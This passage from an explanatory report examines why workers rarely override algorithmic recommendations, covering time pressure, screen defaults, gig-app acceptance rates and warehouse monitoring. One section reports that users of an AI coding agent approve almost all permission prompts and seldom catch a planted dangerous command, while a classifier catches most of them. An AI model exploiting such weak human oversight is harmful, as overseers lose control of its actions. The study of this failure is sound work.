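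The researchers also caution that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each slide is timed. Under a daily quota, a doctor can spend longer on a difficult slide and hurry through the easy ones, so a countdown may exaggerate the effect of time pressure on hard cases. It may also understate the effect of a long shift, since the experts made only 10 timed estimates in each round.

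When people see the AI's advice matters too. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. In an experiment with 316 participants, some worked under time pressure for 20 minutes and others did not. Those under pressure overrelied on the AI more often when they saw its advice before making their own decision than in the other conditions. Participants without time pressure did not show this pattern.

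An earlier experiment with 159 people switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. Participants changed their behavior when the pressure first appeared and kept to the new behavior fairly consistently after the timer was gone. If employees do the same, relaxing a quota may not restore careful review straight away.

Other findings are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite research by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer resisted wrong AI advice better but also rejected correct advice more often. They chose how long to take, so the difficulty of the cases may explain part of this difference.

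The measured effects of time pressure on judgment are therefore modest and depend on the task. The limit in the formula is firmer. A worker who has 480 minutes for 75 cases can't complete ten 20-minute overrides, even if she sees the mistakes clearly.

### Doubling output at a software company

Pressure to produce more can overload reviewers even when they have no quota of their own. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests per engineer. A *pull request* is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

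The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then about 90% of pull requests had its label for AI-authored work, so a reviewer who asked for changes was usually disagreeing with an AI system's output. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
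| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The formula predicts this when cases increase but the time to review them does not. The study by He and colleagues had no comparison company for the review trends, however, and the target itself had little direct effect on output, which rose mostly as developers used AI more. The company also chose to send more code to automated reviewers, so some of the decline in human review was deliberate.

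*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of 224 organizations, found a smaller difference. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a minority of very active contributors may account for it.

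Less review did not cause an obvious drop in quality at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature within 7 or 14 days.

These figures are good evidence against a sudden, large increase in serious defects, because a change that breaks the product is likely to be reverted quickly. They are much weaker evidence of how well people reviewed the code. A merge means that a change was accepted, so the merge rate can stay the same when reviewers approve changes they once would have checked. A revert requires someone to notice the defect, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy.

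For example, suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect. Reviewers catch 25 of them, and developers later notice and revert 10 of the 25 that get through. If busier reviewers catch only 15, then 35 get through. If developers also examine the merged code less, they may still revert only 10. The revert rate stays at 1%, while the number of defects left in the product rises from 15 to 25. Alternatively, the automated reviewers may have caught the 10 additional defects that people missed, which would also leave the revert rate at 1%. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, which companies may discover only later.

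### When a fast review is good enough

Many cases do not need a long review. If a plan covers one eye test a year and a patient claims for two, a doctor does not need to read her medical history. A software engineer can approve a corrected spelling mistake in seconds. Participants in the interview study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described deliberately checking AI output less when the stakes seemed low or they were confident in the system, although they sometimes stopped paying attention without noticing.

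Cigna can make this argument for PxDx, since the procedures are cheap and the list applies the same rule to everyone. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that a vitamin D test is not medically necessary unless the patient has a specific diagnosis and seriously low levels. A fast denial is then proper only if the claim form contains all the information needed to apply the rule. Van Terheyden's form apparently didn't, since the outside reviewer reached a different answer after reading his records.

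Short review times alone don't show whether a doctor made a quick judgment or signed without looking. Access logs would show whether she opened the file in cases where the decision depended on something inside it. An insurer could also give independent physicians a random sample of fast denials to decide again, with the full file and enough time, but without the original decision. At five minutes each, 300 reviews would take 25 hours. If they turned up no mistakes, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Among 300,000 denials, however, even a 1% error rate would mean 3,000 wrongly denied claims, so the insurer would also have to decide how many mistakes it could justify.

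To test the effect of a quota, an employer could lower it for a randomly chosen group of reviewers and have independent experts check the decisions of both groups. If the cases are simple, the extra time should change few decisions. If the group with more time overrides the algorithm more often and its overrides are usually right, the original quota was preventing reviewers from correcting mistakes. The trial would need to run long enough for old habits to fade.

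## Screens that make acceptance the default

Extra minutes make a quota harder to meet, and the screen's layout affects how many extra minutes a worker needs to disagree with the algorithm. When an employer makes the algorithm's recommendation the default, a worker can accept it with one click or none, without forming an opinion, but rejecting it takes more effort.

### How a screen can favor acceptance

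The simplest design is a preselected answer. A benefits officer opens a claim, finds "refuse" already ticked, and only has to press "confirm." The record looks the same whether or not she read the file.

A designer can also make rejecting a recommendation take longer than accepting it. For example, users might accept with one click but have to open a menu, choose a code and confirm the choice on another page to reject. These steps discourage overrides in the same way a mandatory written reason does, though each may seem too trivial to complain about.

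With a timer, a recommendation takes effect without even a click unless someone stops it before a deadline. Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations in a week, has time to open 60 and rejects one in ten of those. The other 40 take effect unread, including about four that she would have rejected. Her override rate is 6%, and it falls to zero if she is off sick that week. The employer could avoid this by passing expired cases to a colleague.

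Bulk approval lets a worker accept a whole list at once, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with denials. To reject one item, she has to find it by opening files she could have approved unseen. A "don't ask again" button extends the approval to future cases.

The order of information can matter even when accepting and overriding a rating each take one click. An officer who sees "high risk" at the top of the page reads the rest of the file with that rating in mind and may pay more attention to the facts that fit it.

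### Effort, endorsement and anchoring

People may stay with a default because changing it takes effort, or because they read it as advice from whoever set it. Seeing the displayed answer may also shift their own estimate toward it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. An employer could test each explanation by changing one feature of the screen.

| Explanation | Change to test it | Result that would support it |
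|---|---|---|
| Effort | Vary the number of clicks it takes to reject the same recommendation | Overrides rise as the number of clicks falls |
| Implied endorsement | Tell some workers that experts chose the default and others that the software picked it at random | Workers reject the random default more often |
| Anchoring | With nothing preselected, show the recommendation to some workers at the start and to others after they enter a first estimate | Final answers are closer to the recommendation when it comes first |

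The anchoring test is imperfect because writing down an estimate also makes people think harder. A cleaner version would show people a number they know is random, which they have no reason to treat as advice.

In the threshold formula, effort adds to c, the burden of an override. A few clicks should hardly matter to a worker with a lot at stake. If she loses 10 from a mistake in either direction and the clicks impose a burden of 0.1, she overrides when she is more than 50.5% sure that the algorithm is wrong. If she loses only 0.2 from a mistake, the same clicks raise the threshold to 75%. Small obstacles therefore have the most influence where nobody holds the worker responsible for the outcome, however much it matters to the claimant.

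An employee may read the default as an endorsement of the algorithm's decision. This can lower p, her estimate that the algorithm is wrong, if she thinks the default reflects expert knowledge. It can also raise Lo, the penalty for a wrong override, if she expects blame for rejecting what her manager seems to want. Anchoring on the default also lowers p, perhaps without her noticing, so she may never privately disagree.

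### What defaults do outside AI

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. In the datasets with a yes-or-no choice, preselecting an option raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points. The effects varied widely. Ten of the 58 results were not statistically significant, and in two, preselecting an option made people less likely to choose it.

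To find out why, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design suggested an endorsement, made switching difficult or presented the default as the status quo. Defaults had larger effects when they suggested an endorsement or seemed to be the status quo, which people may be reluctant to give up. The difficulty of switching made no detectable difference, but few of the experiments made switching hard in the way Chile did when it began requiring a notarized statement from people who didn't want to be organ donors, so this is weak evidence against effort as an explanation. The analysis did not examine anchoring.

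The 27-point average compares a preselected "yes" with a preselected "no." An employer is more likely to be choosing between a preselected answer and a blank one, where the difference may be much smaller. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ-donation study in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 79% when they had to choose for themselves, and 42% when the default was not to donate.

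### Defaults in electronic prescribing

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, made generic drugs the default on its prescription screen by adding a checkbox labeled "dispense as written." Unless the doctor ticked it, the software replaced a brand-name drug with an equivalent generic. Generic prescribing for ten common conditions rose immediately from 75% to 98%.

An earlier Penn design had a much smaller effect. According to *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016), doctors who searched for a brand-name drug saw only generic versions and had to open another tab to find the brand. This raised generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points among internal medicine physicians. The checkbox may have worked better because doctors who entered a brand name out of habit still prescribed the generic, though the two changes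 covered different groups of doctors.

Doctors were more likely to override the checkbox default when they had a reason to. With a single tick, they insisted on the brand name 22% of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid drug whose hormone levels differ from those of its generic version, compared with about 2% for most drugs. The 22% does not include any doctors who preferred Synthroid but left the box empty.

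Defaults have smaller effects on opioid prescriptions in studies with a comparison group. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomly assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx to keep their usual settings or to start every new opioid prescription at 10 tablets. Prescribers could change the number freely. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by about 16 points at the sites with the new default, but it also rose by almost 8 points at the other sites, so about half of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

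Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, rotated the default quantity in two California emergency departments among 5, 10 and 15 tablets and a blank field. HealthLeaders reports that across 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians, each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the prescription. At that rate, raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about two tablets per prescription, compared with ten if everyone accepted the default.

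*Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* describes two other emergency departments that replaced manual entry with a 10-tablet default. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (2026), Lord, Walker and colleagues studied a Memphis hospital that removed a 20-tablet default. Emergency residents then prescribed about five fewer tablets per prescription, while surgical residents' prescribing hardly changed. Neither study had a control group.

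| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug unless the doctor ticks a box, Penn | Prescriptions for generics | 75% | 98% |
| 10-tablet opioid default, Bronx | Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| No change, Bronx comparison sites | Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | 28.4% | 36.0% |
| 10-tablet default instead of manual entry, two emergency departments | Prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets | 20.6% | 43.3% |
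| 20-tablet default removed, Memphis | Average tablets per prescription | 18.2 | 15.4 |

Long-term declines are harder to attribute to a default. In *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions*, Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues (2024) followed a health system that cut its opioid default from 30 pills to 12 in May 2017. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets in 2017 to 21 in 2021. But their data begin in the month of the change, and opioid prescribing was falling across Connecticut at the time. The share of prescriptions below the new default also nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%. Doctors have to change the default to prescribe less than it, so attitudes to opioids had probably changed too.

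The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from a hospital that added a default and later removed it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a study in which doctors initially ordered a platelet count after 7% of blood transfusions. The rate rose to 59.4% when the hospital made the test the default, and fell to 7.5% when it removed the default.

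These results apply only partly to algorithmic advice. A 10-tablet default is the same for every patient, while an algorithm's recommendation depends on the case and may contain information that the worker lacks, so a worker who accepts it unchanged may have made a considered decision. Many of the doctors may also have accepted the default because they had no strong preference between a brand and its generic. But the Synthroid prescriptions suggest that a checkbox alone would keep few nurses from overriding a treatment that they believe will harm a patient. The prescribing trials didn't combine the default with a target or a threat of discipline, either of which could make workers much less willing to tick the same checkbox.

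### Experiments with AI advice

Researchers have tried to reduce overreliance on AI by making people think before they see its answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

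Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to request them, make their own decision first or wait 30 seconds. The table combines these last three designs because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Slower designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly picked | 64% | 48% | n/a |
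| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The slower designs prevented some mistakes when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%, so participants seem to have rejected more good advice too. The experiment also doesn't isolate anchoring, since deciding first worked no better than waiting.

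The slower designs had other drawbacks. A 30-second wait on each of 60 cases would take half an hour of a shift. Participants rated these designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who trusted or liked their version more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefits varied between groups. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, fully correct answers to the questions that the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, they rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites other research in which prompts to deliberate reduced overreliance even though users rated them less favorably.

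An employer that chooses software by asking staff which version they like may therefore pick the one that lets the most mistakes through. A pleasant interface is still useful, because workers may find ways around one they dislike.

Another experiment separates endorsement from anchoring more clearly. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a study in which 292 students predicted other people's results on a math test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose human estimates that nearly matched the model's, so anchoring on the number should have affected both about equally. Students were still less likely to adjust an estimate when it came from the model, which deference to the source can explain.

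Students chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can modify it. But the adjustments reduced accuracy, and students were less likely to correct large errors than small ones. Workers may therefore miss a system's largest errors even when their employer makes its recommendations easy to change.

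*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment that points toward anchoring. Doctors received diagnostic advice labeled as coming from an AI system or a person. The more expert doctors rated advice lower when it was labeled as AI, but its quality affected their diagnoses under either label. Barot suggests that they may have followed the advice because they read it before forming their own opinion.

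Anchoring can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw recommendations became more willing to answer "yes" on weak evidence, but their performance stayed the same. Experts distinguished the cases better than novices but shifted just as much. Each participant made only 20 decisions, and the researchers call for larger studies.

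Suppose a fraud office reviews 100 fraudulent and 100 honest claims. On their own, its staff flag 70 of the fraudulent claims and 10 of the honest ones, so they make 40 mistakes. When a new screen shows them recommendations, they flag 90 fraudulent claims and 30 honest ones. They still make 40 mistakes, but they now accuse three times as many honest people. A manager who checks only overall accuracy would conclude that the new screen made no difference.

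More detail on the screen doesn't necessarily help people judge when to override AI advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and it was correct in about two thirds of those cases. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. A screen that produces more overrides may therefore not be better, and its designer would need to measure overrides of correct and wrong advice separately.

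### Approval prompts in AI coding tools

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its original default was to ask the developer to approve every command or file change, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative." Nothing happens if the developer ignores the prompt, but the easiest way to continue working is to approve it.

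Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. Plans may get more attention because they describe what the developer will receive, while a command is one technical step among dozens.

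A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites "approval fatigue" as the reason users stop paying attention to the prompts.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

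The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers whose own code was at risk. Anthropic also had a product decision to defend. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is large, and it is hard to argue that frequent prompts gave people effective control.

On August 14, 2026, as announced, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, unless a user or administrator had already fixed a different setting. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test. A developer who no longer sees 200 routine prompts may review the few important ones more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

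### When an acceptance default makes sense

Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Let e be the algorithm's error rate, r the share of errors a reviewer catches, h the harm from an error and k the cost of a check. A review then pays for itself only if

e × r × h > k.

Suppose an algorithm assigns invoices to the right department 99% of the time, a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, and each error costs $20 to fix. Each check then prevents an average of 12 cents of harm. If a check takes a minute of a $30-an-hour worker's time, it costs 50 cents, so the employer should let the recommendations take effect without review. If each error costs $2,000, a check prevents an average of $12 of harm and is worth making. This calculation leaves out any new mistakes the reviewer introduces, which would strengthen the case for automatic acceptance.

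An error is easy to reverse only if someone notices it. A department that receives the wrong invoice will send it back, but a patient who loses a week of care may not know that a nurse disagreed with the discharge date. The value of h should include the harm to that patient as well as the cost to the employer.

A good default can also make treatment fairer. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* describes a health system that made 90 days the default supply for statins, which lower cholesterol. The share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. Hispanic patients were 19.9 percentage points less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to get the longer supply before the change, and 6.9 points less likely after it.

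Where errors are serious, a designer can require the extra step for accepting a recommendation instead of for overriding it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists an extra click as one way to slow users down at critical points. The coding prompts suggest that such steps should be rare, because people stop reading a warning that appears all day.

Many defaults are set without any intention to influence decisions. The Memphis hospital set its 20-tablet default to speed up prescriptions. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that people who design choices often misjudge how strongly a default will affect what others choose. An employer may likewise buy software with "accept" already selected and never think about that setting.

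The default becomes the employer's choice once the employer knows its effect and can change it. Administrators of Claude Code can set a default for their whole organization or turn automatic approval off. Garner Health used these settings to make automatic approval the default for all 550 employees. An insurer that can preselect "approve," "deny" or neither makes the same kind of choice. If it preselects "deny," finds that overrides fall and never checks whether the remaining denials are correct, it can't blame the vendor for the result.

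## Penalties for refusing algorithmic assignments in gig and warehouse work

Delivery drivers and warehouse workers receive algorithmic instructions about their own next task, whereas nurses and benefits officers receive recommendations about someone else. For these workers, overriding the algorithm means refusing a job, changing a route or working more slowly than the software requires. They also have more of their own at stake, since a driver who accepts a bad job pays for the fuel, while a nurse who follows a mistaken alert may lose little herself. Their La in the threshold formula is therefore large, so a company that wants them to accept anyway has to make refusing even worse for them.

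A platform can penalize workers for refusing an assignment even when refusal is the default. On the delivery app DoorDash, an offer lapses if the driver doesn't respond before the timer runs out, but according to DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained*, this counts as a decline on her record. She can avoid a decline without accepting the offer only by pausing the app before it arrives.

### How apps count refusals

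The *acceptance rate* is the share of offered jobs that a worker takes. DoorDash calculates it over the last 100 offers. Uber uses the last 100 "exclusive" requests, which go directly to one driver, according to *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates*, its page for drivers in Mexico. Refusing a request on Trip Radar, a separate feature of the app, does not lower the rate.

If a driver needs an 85% acceptance rate over 100 offers, she can refuse 15. Her reasons generally don't affect the calculation, although DoorDash excludes some offers affected by problems such as store closures or system faults. If she turns down 12 jobs because she feels unsafe at the pickup point, she has three refusals left for jobs that pay too little.

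Each refusal stays on a worker's record until she has received 100 newer offers, so how quickly she can raise her acceptance rate depends on when she refused. If she has refused 20 of her last 100 offers, her rate is 80%. To get back to 85%, she has to accept the next five offers if those refusals are the oldest in the record, or the next 85 if they are the most recent.

The apps keep a separate record of jobs that a driver accepts and then drops. DoorDash tracks a driver's completion rate, the share of accepted orders she finishes, and warns that she could lose her account if it falls below 90%. Uber tracks the share she cancels, and under one version of its terms, drivers with a cancellation rate between 4.01% and 10% can't move up to a higher status. DoorDash excuses emergencies, and Uber tries to leave out cancellations that aren't the driver's fault, such as when a passenger doesn't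 show up.

DoorDash penalizes a driver more heavily for dropping a job she has accepted than for refusing it at the start, because dropping it puts her account at risk instead of her rewards. Yet she knows more about the job by the time she drops it, since she may have accepted a delivery that looked reasonable and then found a long line at the restaurant. If DoorDash doesn't excuse her for dropping such jobs, the safest way to avoid them is to refuse doubtful offers at the start, when she has the least information.

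### What drivers lose by refusing

DoorDash sets no minimum acceptance rate for keeping an account, but it uses the rate to decide who gets rewards, including better access to work. DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program* sets out the limits for drivers there.

| Status | Offers she can refuse, per 100 | Accepted orders she can drop, per 100 | How far ahead she can book shifts | Other benefits |
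|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 35 | 5 | 2 days | Priority for the highest-paying offers |
| Gold | 15 | 5 | 3 days | The same, plus eligibility for a weekly bonus |
| Platinum | 15 | 3 | 6 days | The same, plus access to large catering orders |

The driver must also meet a punctuality minimum, and Platinum requires 200 deliveries in the past 30 days. If she falls below Silver, she can still work by booking a shift or by starting when demand is high enough, but she loses the priority that comes with status.

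DoorDash also lets Gold drivers block offers from one store, and Platinum drivers from three, without lowering their acceptance rate. This is a sensible way to avoid a restaurant that always keeps drivers waiting, but it is available only to the drivers who refuse the fewest jobs. It doesn't help a driver whose rate is low because she keeps declining offers from such a restaurant.

A threshold also makes the penalty for refusing very uneven. Suppose 30 of every 100 offers would each leave a driver $2 worse off than waiting for something better. If she must keep an 85% acceptance rate, she can refuse 15 of them without penalty, but a sixteenth refusal can end every benefit that depends on the rate. Taking the other 15 costs her $30, so the status is worth keeping only if it earns her more than that per 100 offers.

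A driver who loses her status may find it hard to get back. Suppose she refuses only jobs that lose her money. While she has priority for good offers, 15% of her offers lose her money, so her acceptance rate is 85%. If she loses that priority after a bad week and the share rises to 30%, her rate falls to 70%. To get back to 85% and regain her status, she would have to accept half of the jobs that lose her money. These figures are invented, and neither company publishes what status is worth to a typical driver.

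Platforms can also withhold information about jobs from workers who have refused too many. Under terms for New Zealand that may since have changed, Uber showed a trip's duration and direction before acceptance only to drivers with a high status and an acceptance rate of at least 85%. Drivers with a lower rate had to raise it by accepting trips without these details. Those who qualified could decline at most 15 trips in 100 if they wanted to keep access to the details.

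### Two Italian cases on rankings and reasons

In December 2020 the Tribunal of Bologna ruled against a rider ranking used by the food delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo had let riders book their shifts in three waves each Monday, and those with the best statistics chose first. A rider lost points for failing to log in to a booked shift or for canceling it less than 24 hours beforehand. Riders with low scores chose from the remaining shifts.

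Three local unions argued that the ranking discriminated against riders who went on strike. The court agreed, because a rider who stayed away to strike lost points just like one who had simply failed to turn up. Deliveroo made exceptions for some events, such as accidents at work and faults in its app. The court took this as evidence that the company could consider the reasons for an absence when it chose to. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000, although the company had already stopped using the system.

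The court objected to treating legally protected absences as unreliability, but its ruling does not prevent a company from preferring reliable workers. An employer can plan better if it knows who will turn up, and a ranking that excused every absence would be easy to abuse. The court did not rule on acceptance rates, but the same objection could apply to them if a driver had a legally protected reason for refusing a job.

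The Italian data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the delivery company Glovo's Italian subsidiary. Foodinho gave riders an "excellence score" that affected their priority in booking shifts. In 2021 the authority fined the company €2.6 million, partly because it had not properly explained the system to riders or given them a way to have a person review the system's decisions. Foodinho contested the fine in court. In 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million over its handling of more than 35,000 riders' data. The authority had opened this second inquiry after a rider died in a road accident and the company sent a standard message saying it had deactivated his account.

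A right to human review would help a rider whose score doesn't account for her reasons for refusing work, if the reviewer could restore her points. The EU's Platform Work Directive and Dutch rulings on Uber also deal with automated decisions about platform workers.

### Refusing together

A single driver has little influence over pay, because the app can offer a job she refuses to someone else. In 2019 two DoorDash drivers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to act together and turn down any delivery that paid less than $7. They expected the app to raise the pay until somebody accepted.

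Suppose an app offers a $4 delivery to three drivers in turn before raising the pay. Drivers in a boycott always refuse it, and other drivers always accept. If 20% of local drivers take part, all three will refuse less than 1% of the time. If 80% take part, all three will refuse about half the time. A small boycott therefore mostly shifts low-paid jobs to other drivers, while its own members' acceptance rates fall and they lose status. Rewards for accepting offers make it harder to recruit enough drivers for a boycott to work.

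#DeclineNow was also a different kind of override from a nurse's or a judge's. Its members didn't need to think that the software had chosen the wrong driver for a job. They could accept its choice of driver and still object to the price. A company that reads every refusal as poor reliability would miss that disagreement.

### The platforms' reasons for discouraging refusals

Uber argues that refusals make passengers and restaurant customers wait longer, and that other drivers may have to travel farther for the pickup. If each driver has 15 seconds to answer and four in a row let the timer run out, the customer waits another minute before anyone sets off.

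Refusals can also be unfair to other drivers. Suppose ten drivers share 200 bad offers. If they split them equally, each driver gets 20. If two drivers refuse all of theirs, the other eight get 25 each. An acceptance threshold can spread the bad jobs more evenly, but it doesn't make them better. The platform could instead raise the pay for a refused job until someone wants it. A penalty lets the company fill the job for less money, with the driver bearing part of the cost. Giving the best offers to high-status drivers also works against the aim of sharing jobs fairly.

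DoorDash and Uber have relaxed some of these rules. DoorDash's *Dasher Rewards Program* states that drivers who fall below its minimum rates lose their rewards but can keep working. DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* describes a newer system that adds up points for six measures, so drivers can make up for a low acceptance rate with punctuality or customer ratings. In some areas, the system also lets all drivers start work at any time. *Does Your Uber Acceptance Rate Matter?*, published by the driver app company Gridwise, reports that Uber now shows all drivers the pay and destination before they accept.

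Other changes increased the penalties for refusing orders. The driver blog Ridesharing Driver noted that DoorDash's rewards program attached acceptance requirements to benefits that previously had none, such as catering orders. In 98.7 The Bomb's *Dasher Diary*, a driver in Amarillo, Texas, wrote that Platinum status required an 80% acceptance rate, compared with 70% under the old program. The driver wanted the status because it allowed work at any time, without booking shifts days ahead. Under the newer points system, DoorDash gives Platinum drivers priority on all offers and says they can expect the shortest waits on average. Low-status drivers can now log in at any time but may wait longer for work.

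Older field research shows why the details on the offer screen matter. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and found that drivers accepted requests they would rather have refused because they worried about their acceptance rates. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, described Uber drivers who had to accept a trip before they knew its destination, risking one too short to be profitable. Both studies predate upfront fares, and their samples are too small to show how often this happened.

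Better information about trips lets a driver stop refusing every trip that might be unprofitable, and makes it easier for her to justify refusing the ones that are. But an 85% acceptance threshold still allows her only 15 refusals per 100 offers. If she can see that 25 of her next 100 offers will lose her money, she still has to take ten of them to keep her status.

### Scoring a driver's route

Delivery companies also use software, such as UPS's ORION, to plan the order of a driver's stops. A driver may change the order because she knows that a shop closes at noon or that a street fills up when school ends. The company can then compare her route with the plan to calculate a *route adherence* score.

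The score depends heavily on the method. On a hypothetical route of 120 stops, a driver moves the 80th stop to 10th place to reach a shop before it closes, and makes the other deliveries in the planned order.

| Method | Matches after the change | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Count the stops made in their planned position | 49 of 120 | 41% |
| Count the stops followed by the planned next stop | 116 of 119 | 97% |

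Her score falls sharply under the first method, because 70 other stops each move back one place, but barely changes under the second. A manager who sees only "41%" could easily think that she ignored the plan for most of the day. Neither score shows whether the change saved a second trip to the shop. Finding that out would require comparing failed deliveries, distance and time with what the original route would have produced.

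The employer has good reasons to want drivers to follow the plan. Drivers may overrate shortcuts they have used for years, and an unexpected change can leave a customer waiting at the wrong time. But scoring a useful change as a failure gives the driver a reason to stop making it, and the company loses information it could have used to correct the software.

### Pace and idle time at Amazon

In an Amazon warehouse, a worker overrides the software by slowing down or stopping. She may want to lift a heavy box carefully, clear a blocked aisle or rest a sore back. Her scanner records the gap in scanning whatever the reason.

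An Amazon warehouse in Baltimore used a system that tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, according to a 2018 letter from a lawyer for the company to the National Labor Relations Board. Amazon dismissed about 300 workers there for low productivity in roughly a year. The company told the news site The Verge, which published the letter in 2019, that supervisors could override the process.

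That gave supervisors a power much like an office reviewer's. A worker who slowed down to lift safely could avoid a warning only if her supervisor knew why and was willing to cancel it. Amazon's statement shows that supervisors could step in, but not how often they did or what they risked if their teams then fell behind.

Documents from Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, published by Vice in 2022, set limits on "time off task," when a worker's scanner recorded no activity. Amazon could dismiss a worker who accumulated two hours of it in one day, or 30 minutes on each of three days within a year. Managers were expected to ask about the longest gaps, so workers had a chance to explain them. But the demand for justification was one-sided throughout the shift, because workers had to account for not scanning but not for scanning so fast that they might get hurt.

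The CNIL, France's data protection authority, examined scanner data from Amazon's French logistics company and fined the company €32 million in December 2023. Its *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains the decision. The scanner data fed into many measures, including 43 for quality alone, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, how many items the worker had scanned in the last hour and any interruptions.

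The CNIL objected to three indicators and to how long Amazon kept the data. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled in December 2025.

| | CNIL | Conseil d'État |
|---|---|---|
| Alert when a worker stores two items less than 1.25 seconds apart | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Record of scanner inactivity lasting over 10 minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Record of certain shorter interruptions | Unlawful | Lawful |
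| Keeping all the indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Fine | €32 million | €15 million |

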